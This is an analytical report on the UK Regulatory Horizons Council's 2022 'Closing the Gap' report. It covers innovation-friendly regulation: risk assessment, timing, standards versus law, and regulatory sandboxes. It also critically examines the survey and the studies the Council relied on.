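# The Regulatory Horizons Council's "Closing the Gap" report on innovation-friendly regulation

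## How the report came to be written, 1998 to 2022

*Closing the Gap* is a report on how the United Kingdom regulates new technology. The Regulatory Horizons Council (the Council), a committee of independent experts that advised the UK government, published it on 15 June 2022. The Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, had commissioned it, but the Council wrote mainly for regulators and the officials who design regulation. Its central claim is that the UK already had enough principles for good regulation and needed to act on them. Most regulators accepted the principles and thought they were following them, yet innovators kept running into regulatory barriers. The Council made twelve recommendations to bring practice closer to these principles.

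### Regulators and the Council

A UK regulator applies the rules in one field and checks that people keep to them. The Civil Aviation Authority does this for flying, Ofcom for broadcasting and telecoms, and Ofwat for the water companies of England and Wales. A regulator typically gets its powers from an Act of Parliament, which sets out its duties (the aims it must pursue) and its functions (what it may do, such as grant licences, cap prices or impose fines). It cannot go beyond the Act, but its officials make many judgements within it, and general principles of good regulation exist to guide them. Most regulation begins as an attempt to prevent harm. The Council accepts that regulation "does not exist to promote innovation", but argues that it affects innovation a good deal.

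The idea for the Council came from *Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a 2019 White Paper (a formal statement of government plans) from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" was the government's phrase for the changes that artificial intelligence, gene editing and robotics were bringing. Ministers argued that technology often moved faster than regulation could adapt, leaving firms with needless obstacles and citizens with outdated protections. They cited a finding that only 29% of businesses thought the government's approach helped new products reach the market efficiently.

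The new Council would watch for upcoming technologies, talk to innovators, regulators and civil society, and advise on which rules to change first. Civil servants would support it, and its recommendations would go to a group of ministers under the Business Secretary. It could not make anyone act on them. Regulators had no legal duty even to reply, a difficulty that members discussed in June 2022, according to the Council's minutes.

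The government named Cathryn Ross as the Council's first chair in February 2020 (Research Professional News, *First chair of Regulatory Horizon Council appointed*, 2020). Ross had run Ofwat and was by then director of regulatory affairs at the telecoms company BT. According to City AM's *BT executive appointed by government to scrutinise tech regulation*, chairing the Council while working for BT was likely to raise questions about a conflict of interest, because technological change would affect BT's projects and investments. The Council had a formal process for declaring such interests. Five more members joined for two-year terms: the eye surgeon and researcher Alastair Denniston, Andy Greenfield of the Medical Research Council's Harwell Institute, the writer and peer Matt Ridley, the Edinburgh professor Joyce Tait, and the consultant Parag Vyas (Innogen, *Joyce Tait joins the Regulatory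 Horizons Council*).

In August 2020 the members chose fusion energy, drones, medical devices and genetic technologies for their first studies, which gave them concrete cases to reason from. Drone operators, for instance, had to supply safety data that they could gather only by flying. With genetic technologies, members came to think that the familiar dispute over whether to regulate the process or the product mattered less than what happened after that choice. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Cathryn Ross on the Regulatory Horizons Council and Re-Imagining Regulation* (2022), Ross said that fusion investors were desperate to know how the government would regulate the technology, and preferred a known regime to an unknown one. The Council found that clear, well-timed rules could help a technology develop, she said, although many people had expected it to call for deregulation.

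### The principles the Council inherited

The Council tabulates twelve earlier statements of principle in the report. The oldest dates from 1998, when the Better Regulation Task Force published five:

- Proportionality: regulators should intervene only when necessary, with remedies that suit the risk.
- Accountability: they should justify their decisions and face public scrutiny.
- Consistency: rules should fit together, and regulators should apply them fairly.
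- Transparency: regulators should be open and keep rules simple.
- Targeting: they should concentrate on the problem and limit side effects.

Parliament put much the same five ideas into the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006. The Regulators' Code followed under that Act in April 2014. Under the Code, regulators should help firms comply and grow, make it easy for firms to talk to them, base their work on risk, share information, give clear guidance and be transparent. The Deregulation Act 2015 created the Growth Duty, which obliges specified regulators to consider how their actions affect economic growth.

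The Council found that the Regulators' Code used the word "risk" eleven times and never used "innovation". This is weak evidence, because the Code is about how regulators treat the businesses they oversee, and a rule can suit newcomers without using the word. The Council concluded only that those who drafted the older principles may not have considered innovation. George Freeman, a Member of Parliament who spoke to the Council in March 2021, had put the point more usefully, saying that the Code dealt with the firms that regulators oversee today and risked neglecting the future.

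Later lists did address innovation directly. The fullest account of the thinking behind them is *Renewing Regulation*, which the innovation foundation Nesta published in March 2019. Nesta called its approach "anticipatory regulation", meaning that regulators look ahead, engage early and revise their rules as a technology develops. Under its six principles, regulators should be inclusive and collaborative, bringing in the public where a technology raises ethical issues; future-facing, with strategies that can cope with uncertainty; and proactive, meeting innovators early enough to respond before a problem grows. They should also be iterative, testing and revising where they would once have settled a question and left it; outcomes-based, focusing more on whether companies achieve a defined goal than on whether they follow a set procedure; and experimental, trying different responses while a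 technology is young and no national or global standard exists.

Nesta insisted that none of this implied more regulation or less, and thought that "more or less" was usually the wrong question. It was thinking of the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when politicians treated regulation as red tape and paid little attention to the dangers of financial innovation. Nesta also found that regulators in several countries were already applying its principles, but piecemeal and rarely in their core work, a finding that anticipated the Council's main complaint.

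Brexit led to two more lists of principles. The Prime Minister set up the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, whose members included Freeman, to find uses for the UK's new freedom from EU rules. In June 2021 the taskforce called for regulation that was proportionate, forward-looking, outcome-focused, collaborative, experimental and responsive, which is close to Nesta's list. The government's own paper, "The Benefits of Brexit", set out five principles in 2022: a "sovereign" approach based on UK law, leading the way on new technologies, proportionality, keeping what works in practice, and high standards at home and abroad.

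### Why the Council did not write another list

In its Innovation Strategy of July 2021, the government formally asked the Council to consider how regulation could best support innovation, "including looking at whether there are a set of high-level guiding principles" for any sector. Members had already discussed possible principles for "pro-innovation regulation" in March 2021. They had also discussed whether a "societal benefit principle" could counter the precautionary principle, the doctrine that regulators should guard against a possible harm before the evidence for it is firm. Freeman told them at the same meeting that the Taskforce wanted an "innovation principle" to replace the precautionary principle.

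On 4 August 2021, within weeks of the report being commissioned, the members agreed to concentrate on the gaps between the principles of innovation-friendly regulation and practice. They explain in the report that others had already made many attempts to list such principles. Nearly everyone they spoke to supported being "proportionate" and "outcome focused". The difficulty was in applying the principles, so the members asked where practice fell furthest short of them and how to close those gaps.

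The project's working title was "pro-innovation regulatory principles". In the Technology Policy Institute interview, Ross gave another reason why the published title has "innovation friendly" instead. When the members "examined our collective conscience", Ross said, they found that they did not want to favour innovation for its own sake. Regulators exist to prevent harm, and one can fairly ask them not to unduly hinder new technology while doing so. The change moved the Council some way from the Taskforce, which wanted regulators to promote innovation.

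The Council took the principles as given and did not examine whether regulators who follow them get better results. Nesta had said in 2019 that there was little robust evidence on which regulatory practices work, or where, and had proposed that at least a tenth of any government funding for regulatory experiments should pay for evaluation. A government study of January 2020, which the Council summarises in Annex B of *Closing the gap* (2022), similarly found limited evidence on the effects of innovation-friendly methods, mainly because few people had invested in evaluating them. A regulator could therefore put the principles fully into practice and still not know whether doing so had improved innovation or safety.

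### Four themes and six focal points

The Council drew four themes from the lists written with innovation in mind. The first is collaboration. Nobody knows how people will take up a new technology, so regulators need to hear from other regulators, the public, academics, both new and established firms, and bodies abroad. The second combines proportionality and adaptability, under which regulators weigh benefits as well as risks and keep learning as the technology changes. The third is a focus on outcomes, which means avoiding prescriptive rules where possible and using tools such as standards. The fourth is looking ahead, which means watching for new technologies and thinking early about what, if anything, regulators will need to do about them.

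In "The Benefits of Brexit" the government had promised a "renewed regulatory framework" under its five principles. Recommendation 1 asked the government to make sure that the four themes were reflected throughout that framework. The Council named the Better Regulation Executive, which is responsible for regulatory reform across departments, and the Brexit Opportunities Unit to do this. The request was modest. It was also slightly odd, because the Council had decided that the UK did not need another list, but then condensed the existing lists into a short one and asked ministers to adopt it.

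Most of the report deals with the six areas where the Council saw practice falling furthest short. It calls them focal points:

1. Regulators should weigh the benefits of a technology as well as its risks, and count lost innovation among the costs of a rule.
2. They should be open about the value judgements they make, and should consult people beyond the established interests.
3. They should understand how a new product will attract investment and pay its way.
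4. They should consider alternatives to legislation, such as standards and guidance, before or alongside law.
5. They should get the timing right, since a rule can come too early, come too late or go out of date.
6. They should welcome outside expertise and be willing to learn, while innovators do their part by developing products responsibly.

### The evidence

The Council drew on a literature review, discussions, case studies, a survey and what its members had learned from the four technology studies. The literature review covered only nine papers, which the Council found by following references from one publication to the next. Four of the nine came from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which had set the Council up, so the agreement among the nine is weaker evidence than it looks.

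Council members held discussions with UK regulators, officials from other countries, innovators and academic specialists. The 26 case studies range from drone rules in Rwanda to a British public dialogue on mitochondrial replacement, a fertility treatment. The Council offers them chiefly as illustrations of good practice. They show that good practice is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

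The survey, described in Annex A of *Closing the gap* (2022), is the only part of the evidence with numbers. In the summer of 2021 the Council offered an online questionnaire to two existing networks with a combined membership of 58 regulators. Eighteen (31%) replied, ranging from Ofcom and the Health and Safety Executive to the body that regulates farriers. The questions followed themes from Nesta, the World Economic Forum and the OECD, so in effect the Council was asking regulators how far they followed the published principles.

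| What regulators reported | Number out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Engage regularly with other regulators | 18 |
| Engage regularly with small and medium-sized firms | 15 |
| Engage regularly with start-ups | 10 |
| Engage regularly with venture capitalists | 5 |
| Use scenario planning to explore how a policy area might develop | 12 |
| Involve businesses in designing rules | 12 |
| Work with international partners | 15 |
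| Lack the resources to engage more widely | 10 |
| See technologies "falling through the cracks" between regulators as a challenge | 14 |

Scenario planning means working through several possible futures to see what each would require. Five more regulators used it for other purposes, and only one did not use it at all. All 18 did some horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may need a regulatory response. Fourteen used it mainly to gather information, and just one to explore how different trends might combine. The annex also mistakenly gives two different figures for the number of regulators seeing significant innovations every year, 15 in the Council's summary and 12 in its table of results.

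The Council acknowledged that it had approached networks that were easy to reach, and it declined to generalise from the replies and avoided percentages. Even in a random sample from a large population, 10 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The 18 were not a random sample. One of the two networks, the Regulators' Innovation Network, exists for regulators with a keen interest in innovation, so the replies probably give too favourable a picture of regulators as a whole. The 18 do not include the Financial Conduct Authority or the energy regulator Ofgem, whose work supplies some of the case studies, or the medicines regulator.

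Another problem is that the regulators were describing themselves. A regulator that met one start-up last year and one that meets them every week could tick the same box. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that regulators are fairly open and forward-looking, which does not fit well with the report's claim of a gap. The unflattering answers probably deserve more weight, because a regulator gains little by admitting that it does not talk to start-ups (eight did not) or to venture capitalists (thirteen did not). The same reasoning does not apply to complaints about resources, which any public body has reason to make.

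The survey also did not question innovators. The Council based its claim that innovators still face barriers on its conversations with them, its technology studies and individual examples. In one example, the chemical company BASF abandoned products in development because of the process and uncertainty surrounding EU rules on genetically modified organisms.

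## How the 2022 report would decide whether, when and how to regulate

The Council starts from proportionality, which had been official policy since 1998. It worried that when nobody knows much about a new technology, regulators dwell on the risks and hold back things that would have done good. It therefore asks them to examine the risk more closely, to count the harm that a rule might do, and to consider leaving the technology alone for the time being. It also wants them to judge particular uses of a technology, because the risks depend on the use. (A drone over farmland is a different matter from a drone over a crowd.)

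### Assessing a risk

The Council asks regulators to establish five things about a possible harm:

1. **Size.** A larger harm can justify a costlier rule. Damage to health or the environment counts as well as money, and regulators should estimate its scale even where they cannot put a figure on it.
2. **Nature.** A permanent harm that nobody can reverse or compensate justifies stronger action than one that passes or that money can put right.
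3. **Who bears it.** The case for acting is stronger if the victims are less able to protect themselves or to recover. They may include future generations, and they may not be the people who benefit from the technology.
4. **How near it is, and how fast it is approaching.** One sign is how quickly people are accepting uses of the technology.
5. **The chain of events that would produce it.** If the danger lies in misuse, a regulator could keep the product off the market, but it could also make misuse less likely. A regulator that does not understand the chain may overlook the cheaper remedy.

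Oddly, the list has no separate entry for how likely the harm is, though a remote chance of disaster calls for a different response than a near certainty of one. The last two points relate to likelihood, but a regulator would have to make its own estimate.

The remedy also depends on the nature of the harm, as the Council had explained in *Reforming the framework for better regulation* (2021), its response to a government consultation. If an activity is likely to cause widespread, irreversible harm to people who could not cope with it, there may be a case for restricting it in advance. If the harm is limited and reversible, a scheme that compensates people afterwards may be enough.

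### Counting the harm a rule can do

Once regulators understand the risk, proportionality requires them to choose the tool that will address it at the lowest overall cost. The Council admits that this can be hard, because the choice may be between an expensive rule that will probably work and a cheaper one that may not. It adds a step of its own, in which regulators should ask how the rule would affect innovation and count any lost benefits among its costs.

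A rule can block a technology outright, or require an approval that takes so long that a small firm runs out of money. It can also put a newcomer under a regime built for the established firms whose business the newcomer threatens. Those firms already know how to work within it. There may also be a "chilling effect", where other innovators decide not to try.

The Council thought officials were likely to miss these losses. In its 2021 response, it argued that regulators give too much weight to problems that have already happened and too little to benefits that a rule may prevent. It also thought impact assessments often came too late, when changing course would be embarrassing or impractical for a regulator, and asked for earlier independent scrutiny.

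Recommendation 3 of the 2022 report is that every cost-benefit analysis and impact assessment should cover the effect on innovation, and that decision-makers should consider that effect when deciding whether and when to act. The Better Regulation Executive would write the guidance with the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises impact assessments. The Council acknowledges that the idea was not new. The government had promised in 2019 to pilot an "innovation test", and Google's UK arm had called for something similar.

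The Council wanted officials to think about lost innovation and use their judgement rather than follow a formula. In 2021 it opposed "one in, x out" rules, under which officials must remove old regulation whenever they add new, and warned that scorecards and targets would create perverse incentives. This approach is sensible, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether officials have thought about lost innovation.

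### "Do nothing" as a watching brief

Official guidance already required departments to consider doing nothing. According to the 2021 response, the "do nothing" option in an impact assessment could be cursory and looked as though it was written to be rejected.

The Council says a regulator should hold back if, after working through the analysis, it finds that the alternatives carry a significant risk of doing more harm than good. Meanwhile, it should keep studying how people use the technology and what effects it has, so that it can step in if the balance of harm and benefit changes. The Council recognises that this is a hard choice, because a regulator that holds back while harm is visible may seem to be failing at its job.

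Decisions to wait can also go unnoticed, because a department that proposes no change does not have to submit an impact assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell deliberate monitoring from neglect. In 2021 the Council suggested that ministers ask regulators to report on where they had held back, but none of the twelve recommendations in the 2022 report includes this. The report also does not explain how a regulator should decide that it has watched for long enough.

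### An invented example

Suppose that a new technology will bring £100m of benefit and £40m of expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its likelihood). These figures, and all the others in this example, are invented. The regulator has three options:

- A ban costs £5m to run. It removes all the harm and loses all the benefit.
- A safety standard costs £10m. It removes 60% of the harm and loses 10% of the benefit.
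- A watching brief costs £1m and changes nothing else.

The table compares each option with leaving the technology alone and not monitoring it.

| £ million | Harm prevented | Cost of the measure | Net value, ignoring lost benefit | Benefit lost | Net value, counting lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 40 | 5 | 35 | 100 | −65 |
| Standard | 24 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Watching brief | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

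This example illustrates the Council's argument. A regulator that ignores lost benefits will choose the ban, even though counting them would make the standard the best option and the ban by far the worst.

The result is sensitive to the estimates, though. If the standard loses 20% of the benefit, its net value falls to −6 and the watching brief is the better option. The two options break even at a loss of 15%, and a regulator looking at a young technology will rarely know whether the loss will be above or below that. The estimate of total benefit matters just as much. If it is £150m, a 10% loss is enough to cancel the standard's advantage.

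Such estimates are often little better than guesses. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe whose supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, accepts that the benefits of an innovation can be very difficult to quantify in advance. The people best placed to make these estimates are often those selling the product. The LSE's *How does regulation shape innovation?*, a note of a discussion among regulators in November 2018, records a warning that not every claim about an innovation and its impact was correct.

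The sums also leave out whether the harm is reversible. The table treats certain losses of £40m that a firm can refund the same as a 1% chance of a permanent £4bn disaster, because the expected harm is £40m in both cases. A watching brief is worth more than −1 in the first case, because the regulator can act once the losses start to appear, but in the second it may be too late by then. The figures also don't show who suffers, although the Council lists this among the questions a regulator should ask.

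### Getting the timing right

The Council uses the term "pacing problem" for the difficulty of keeping rules in step with technology. A regulator that acts early may know too little to write a sensible rule. It may outlaw a useful design it had not thought of, or impose costs when the innovator is least able to bear them. If it waits too long, an accident may destroy public trust first, and the regulator may then face pressure for harsher rules than the risk justifies.

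The Council's main example of the harm caused by delaying regulation is fusion energy, whose investors were waiting for clear rules. It was unclear which regulator would be in charge, and developers had reached the point where further work might prove unnecessary or be the wrong kind. Such uncertainty does the most damage to technologies that need a lot of money many years before they earn any.

The Council uses vaping to illustrate the value of waiting to regulate. E-cigarettes were not subject to the tight rules on smoking, and the Council credits them with large improvements in smokers' health, citing an estimate that they are at least 95% safer than cigarettes. But it also says that British product-safety rules worked far better than prohibition in the United States, India and Australia. If so, vaping is at least partly an example of the success of light regulation rather than the absence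 of regulation. The 95% figure also compares vaping only with smoking, so it supports the argument for smokers who switch, but not for people who would otherwise have used neither.

E-scooters were subject to strict rules that had not kept up with the technology. Shops could sell them, but British law classed them as motor vehicles, and they could not meet requirements such as those for lights and number plates. Riding a private one on a public road or pavement could bring a £300 fine. Many people bought and rode them anyway. Halfords reported a 71% rise in sales in November 2020, and the Metropolitan Police seized more than 3,600 in 2021. The government had allowed trials of rental scooters from July 2020 while it considered changing the law. The Council's main text lists e-scooters as an unregulated technology, but its own case study contradicts this.

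The Council concedes that it cannot say whether regulating too early or too late is worse for society. That seems right in general, but the risk assessment does help in particular cases. Regulating too late is the more dangerous mistake where the harm would be permanent, while regulating too early is more dangerous where the harm would be small and easy to repair.

The Council wants rules that regulators can revise, since the timing will almost certainly be wrong in some respect. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date, or after an event such as a certain level of take-up, unless someone explicitly decides to keep or adapt it. A post-implementation review assesses what a rule has done, but it takes time and staff and tends to lose out to urgent work. For this reason, some regulators told the Council that they preferred automatic expiry, which makes it easier to get the resources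 for a proper review. The Council also recommends sandboxes and horizon scanning.

Sunset clauses have a drawback that the Council does not discuss. Investors who want settled rules, as the fusion investors did, may not welcome rules that could lapse in five years.

Reviewers of a regulation normally study the firms that acted because of it, and so miss those that gave up. In its 2021 response, the Council proposed open-ended interviews with firms in and around the market to find out which had dropped an idea because of the rules. It did not think that bringing forward the compulsory review from five years to two was necessarily the right approach.

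### Law, standards and guidance

The Council generally prefers softer tools because they are easier to change. An Act of Parliament can take years to draft and is hard to amend. Standards are easier to adapt, and best-practice guides are easier still.

In 2021, the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform had proposed a "common law approach", with fewer rules written into codes and more developed through precedent. The Council agreed that codes cope badly with inventions nobody foresaw, but it questioned the legitimacy of letting rules grow out of individual decisions, because some of those decisions belong to Parliament. It also objected that court cases are slow and expensive, and that a ruling on one firm's circumstances may be little guide to anyone else. Without an offence in statute, enforcement could depend on wealthy customers suing businesses after the harm had happened.

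The Council prefers the model that Britain adopted for its privatised utilities in the 1980s and 1990s. Under this model, regulators have statutory duties but wide discretion, and firms can challenge their decisions through appeals and judicial review. The Council calls the model "highly successful" but offers no evidence, though its chair had run one of these regulators, Ofwat.

In the 2021 response the Council also considered whether regulators should have a duty to promote innovation. It rejected a duty that would rank equally with protecting the public, because people who lost trust in the regulator would lose trust in the technology too. It had some sympathy for a lesser duty, but worried that a regulator with too many duties has no real guidance. It thought ministers could set priorities through published policy statements, provided they kept out of day-to-day decisions.

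Standards are technical specifications that firms usually adopt by choice. The Council cites screw threads, shipping containers and mobile networks as cases where agreeing on a standard opened up a market. Industry writes standards, so they tend to reflect how products work. But firms that can spare people for the committees may shape a standard to suit themselves, and standards bodies have no obligation to act in the public interest. The Council wants innovators on these committees, and says decision-makers who cannot arrange this should allow for the bias. Firms can also shape law to suit themselves. In one of the Council's examples, makers of compact fluorescent bulbs influenced the ban on incandescent bulbs, which delayed the arrival of LEDs.

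Recommendation 8 asks the government to consider standards and other alternatives to legislation. The government was to have a system by winter 2022 in which departments would legislate only in exceptional cases. They would consult an "Alternatives Team" in the Better Regulation Executive, as the government had already promised.

Guidance has a different weakness, which is that it can become binding in practice. Financial firms told the Council that they felt bound by "guidance" that had never gone through a proper cost-benefit analysis, and that supposedly flexible principles had become hard rules that favoured firms with large balance sheets. One suggestion was an appeal system modelled on football's video referee. The Financial Conduct Authority replied that it did not intend to turn guidance into hard law. It saw guidance as a "safe harbour", meaning that a firm that followed it could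 be confident of not being punished.

The Council did not decide who was right, but observed that if firms even believe guidance is compulsory, they will treat it that way and the flexibility disappears. A safe harbour can easily have this effect, since a cautious firm will not leave it. Meyers and de Streel describe the same problem in the EU's AI Act. Developers of general-purpose AI models can choose whether to sign a code of practice, but the European Commission has said that those who do not will face more requests for information. Meyers and de Streel propose that regulators treat guidance as one safe way to comply, and not presume that a firm which chooses another way is breaking the rules.

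### Three cases that test the argument

The Council cites REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, as an example of a rule that hurt innovation. REACH required heavy testing before firms could bring new substances to market, and companies moved money from research into compliance. The Council's source, the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), had more mixed findings. According to a trade-press summary (Lubes'n'Greases' *Last Word*), the study found harm to competitiveness, but also more research and development and more replacement of existing substances, which counts as innovation under the official definition.

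The Council also describes REACH's aim as promoting innovation and protecting health and the environment, in that order. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2013) puts protection first. The order matters to the verdict because a fair test of REACH has to include the harm it prevented. European Commission staff later acknowledged that nobody had quantified the overall benefits to health and the environment since the original estimates. The Council worries that officials overlook innovation because lost products are invisible, but the illnesses that REACH prevented are just as hard to see.

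Gubbels, Pelkmans and Schrefler made a better criticism of REACH. They doubted that small firms could cope with it and wanted any later review to be based on risk instead of hazard. A hazard is the harm a substance could do, while the risk depends on how people are exposed to it. This distinction is close to the Council's point about the chain of events.

The report presents the EU's directive on end-of-life vehicles as a success. The directive set targets for carmakers, including reusing or recycling 85% of a vehicle's weight, and restricted hazardous materials. The Council says the directive led to cars that are easier to dismantle, new recycling networks and research into recovering shredded waste, but gives no figures for these effects or for the cost.

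Both measures were binding law, so a preference for softer tools cannot explain why one did better than the other, if it did. The content of the requirements may matter more. The vehicle targets let manufacturers choose how to meet them, whereas REACH required firms to complete set tests before they could sell. Meyers and de Streel conclude from the economic literature that rules favour innovation most when they set ambitious goals and let firms choose the method. They also report that studies, mainly of environmental rules, have often found an inverted-U relationship between strictness and innovation. Very weak rules impose paperwork without changing behaviour, stricter ones push firms to innovate, and beyond some point firms give up and leave the market.

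Ofcom's approach to broadband illustrates the case for holding back. In March 2021 it decided not to cap the wholesale price of full-fibre broadband, which runs fibre all the way to the building, because it wanted companies to invest in new networks. TelecomTV's *UK regulator offers pricing flexibility for top-end full fibre broadband* reported that Ofcom still protected the price of entry-level services and that price regulation might return after ten years. BT welcomed the decision because it gave some certainty about the returns on a £12bn investment plan, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Wholesale Fixed Telecoms Market Review 2021-26* (2021). A regulator that announces it will hold back can therefore give investors much of the clarity that the fusion developers lacked.

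Full fibre reached 19% of UK premises in 2021 and 78% by July 2025, according to Ofcom figures in ISPreview's *Ofcom Set Out 2026 Market Review Changes to Boost UK Gigabit Broadband* (2026). Ofcom had hoped for this growth, but it does not show how much a price cap would have slowed the work, because rival builders also had access to Openreach's ducts and poles, and public subsidy supported some areas. Ofcom kept monitoring the market and adjusted the rules as it grew. In its 2026 review it kept the pricing flexibility and extended the entry-level cap from services of 40 Mbit/s to those of 80 Mbit/s, as TelecomTV's *Ofcom finds even ground with FTTX update* reported.

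## What the 2022 report says about sandboxes, regulators' skills and joint working

Regulators can learn about a technology by watching what other people do with it, or by supervising a small trial of a new product, called a sandbox. The Regulatory Horizons Council wanted more sandboxes. It also thought that regulators needed more expertise, more joint work and a wider range of people to talk to.

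### How a sandbox works

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first regulatory sandbox in 2015, for financial technology firms, or "fintechs". Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, describe its four steps:

1. **Application.** The firm submits a plan for the test, including how it will judge success and protect customers.
2. **Selection.** The FCA picks firms that offer a genuine innovation, could benefit UK consumers and need its help.
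3. **Testing.** A case officer helps the firm design the test and obtain a restricted authorisation. The firm then tries its product on a limited number of customers for about six months and reports regularly.
4. **Exit.** The firm submits a final report. It may then apply for permanent authorisation or rethink its business.

Meanwhile the regulator sees how customers use the product and what goes wrong, and can change its rules if they do not suit it. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), rules often fit technologies such as blockchain and AI poorly.

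Sandboxes differ in how far the ordinary rules still apply. The Council says that a sandbox is not a shortcut and that firms must run their trials within existing law. However, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) quotes a 2018 definition from the energy regulator Ofgem, under which innovators run trials "without some of the usual rules applying". The two descriptions are compatible if the regulator relaxes only the rules it has the legal power to relax.

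In Italy and South Korea, the government can temporarily lift legal requirements. Under Italy's "right to innovate", introduced in 2020, a firm or university that runs into a legal obstacle can ask a ministry for a temporary exemption. The ministry considers the idea's feasibility, novelty and possible effects, then sets conditions and a time limit. If the trial succeeds, the ministry decides whether to change the law for everyone. The Council gives no results from any Italian trial. It cites a 2019 World Bank ranking of Italy as 51st for entrepreneurship, but that was before the scheme existed.

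Korea's exemptions cover smart-city projects in limited areas, for up to six years, after a committee review and local consultation. They apply to six fields, including drones, self-driving vehicles and the use of personal data. The government had approved 25 projects. One of them, a bus that changes its route according to demand, cut average waiting times by 70% and travel times by 40%. The Council does not say whether any of the 25 projects led to a permanent change in the rules.

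The Council's clearest example of using trials to develop rules comes from Japan. The transport ministry exempted self-driving cars from some ordinary requirements so that companies could test them, and developed voluntary technical standards with the industry. It revises those standards using trial data and intends to finalise them only when the technology is in wide enough use.

### What Ofgem learned from its sandbox

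Ofgem invited applications to its energy sandbox in February 2017 and again in October. It received 67 expressions of interest and enabled seven sandboxes, three from the first round and four from the second.

Strict selection does not seem to have been the main reason. Many innovators did not understand the energy rules, and in most cases Ofgem could tell them how to go ahead without a sandbox. When an idea really was impossible, the cause was usually a mix of licences, industry codes, charging arrangements, systems and customary practice, so waiving one rule would often have achieved little. Ofgem also found that innovators were more interested in launching businesses than in running trials, and that start-ups were keen to show investors that their regulatory risk was low.

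In July 2020 Ofgem replaced the application windows with a service that was always open, so that firms would not feel forced to ask for help too soon.

Ofgem's finding suggests that a regulator should offer good advice before it builds a sandbox, since advice is probably cheaper and can help many more firms. The Council reports this finding, but in Recommendation 9 it calls for more sandboxes and does not mention advice.

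### Cautions, and the case for scaleboxes

The Council had heard that taking part in a sandbox could give a firm a competitive advantage. It therefore warned regulators against bias in choosing participants and against entry requirements that would be too heavy for small firms or unusual business models. Fixed application windows could also delay innovation and favour whichever firms happened to be ready. The Kalifa Review, an independent review of UK fintech, had recommended that the FCA accept applications on a rolling basis, and the FCA was doing so.

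Another complaint was that sandboxes help with a small test but not with what comes next. Several people told the Council that young firms often sell themselves to an established company at this stage because they cannot cope with the growing burden of regulation. The Council accepts that such sales also happen for other reasons, including big companies wanting to remove a possible competitor.

A scalebox is meant to help firms through this stage. The Council does not define the term, but it describes the FCA's plan for a "regulatory nursery", in which the regulator would stay in close contact with firms just after authorising them. In its summary, the Council says UK regulators "pioneered" both sandboxes and scaleboxes. That is fair for sandboxes, but the FCA was still planning the nursery.

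In Recommendation 9, the Council asks regulators and policymakers to make more use of rules that can change over time, including through sandboxes and scaleboxes, and to share what they learn. It sets no date or target for this.

### Evidence on whether sandboxes work

Cornelli and colleagues studied whether the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise money. The FCA accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, and the main analysis covers 56 of them. The researchers compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. The effect on the amount raised faded after about two years.

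Firms raised nothing in most quarters, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, which makes the 15% figure depend on the units used to measure the money. They report that other methods gave similar results. The rise in the chance of raising money does not have this problem.

A larger difficulty is that the FCA chooses promising firms with well-developed plans, which might have attracted investors anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones deals with much of this problem, because the FCA chose both. But firms may still enter the sandbox when they are about to launch, which is also when they look for money. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered. They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered, and again found a gain of about 15%.

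Hellmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same sandbox. They matched 38 entrants with 38 other high-growth start-ups of the same age and industry. The entrants raised money in 17% of quarters and the others in 13%, but the entrants did no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA was picking stronger firms, or that stronger firms were applying.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that the chance of raising money fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry, with a margin of error of about seven points. The 3.1-point rise in the other study is well within that range. Hellmann and colleagues' sample was too small to detect or rule out an effect of that size. Neither study compares entrants with firms that the FCA only just rejected, which would be a better test.

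Hellmann and colleagues also found signs of a wider benefit. Two or three quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money, possibly because other firms can copy a solution that the regulator has already accepted. The effect was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they tested, so the finding is promising but tentative.

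The published version of the first study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that firms that entered the sandbox were more likely to survive and took out more patents. But funding, survival and patents all benefit the firm. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, objects that such evidence does not show whether the innovations help anyone else, or how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly. This is a strong objection to the Council's case, which rests largely on what regulators learn. None of these studies measured whether the sandbox led the FCA to write better rules.

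The funding results also support the Council's worry about unfair advantage. Cornelli and colleagues think that investors treat acceptance into the sandbox partly as an endorsement. If so, some of the money that accepted firms raised might otherwise have gone to firms that the FCA turned away.

### Sharing experts and looking ahead together

Regulators need staff who understand what they are testing, but the Council thought that many were struggling to keep up with AI, machine learning and big data, which affect almost every sector. It did not expect each regulator to solve this by hiring, because specialists were scarce and in demand, and their knowledge would soon go out of date.

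Recommendation 11 is that regulators share experts. The government could give existing bodies, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an explicit duty to help regulators, or set up a shared panel. Several such bodies already advised ministers and departments, but not independent regulators. The competition regulator had its own data unit and could share its knowledge through two networks, though these did not cover every regulator.

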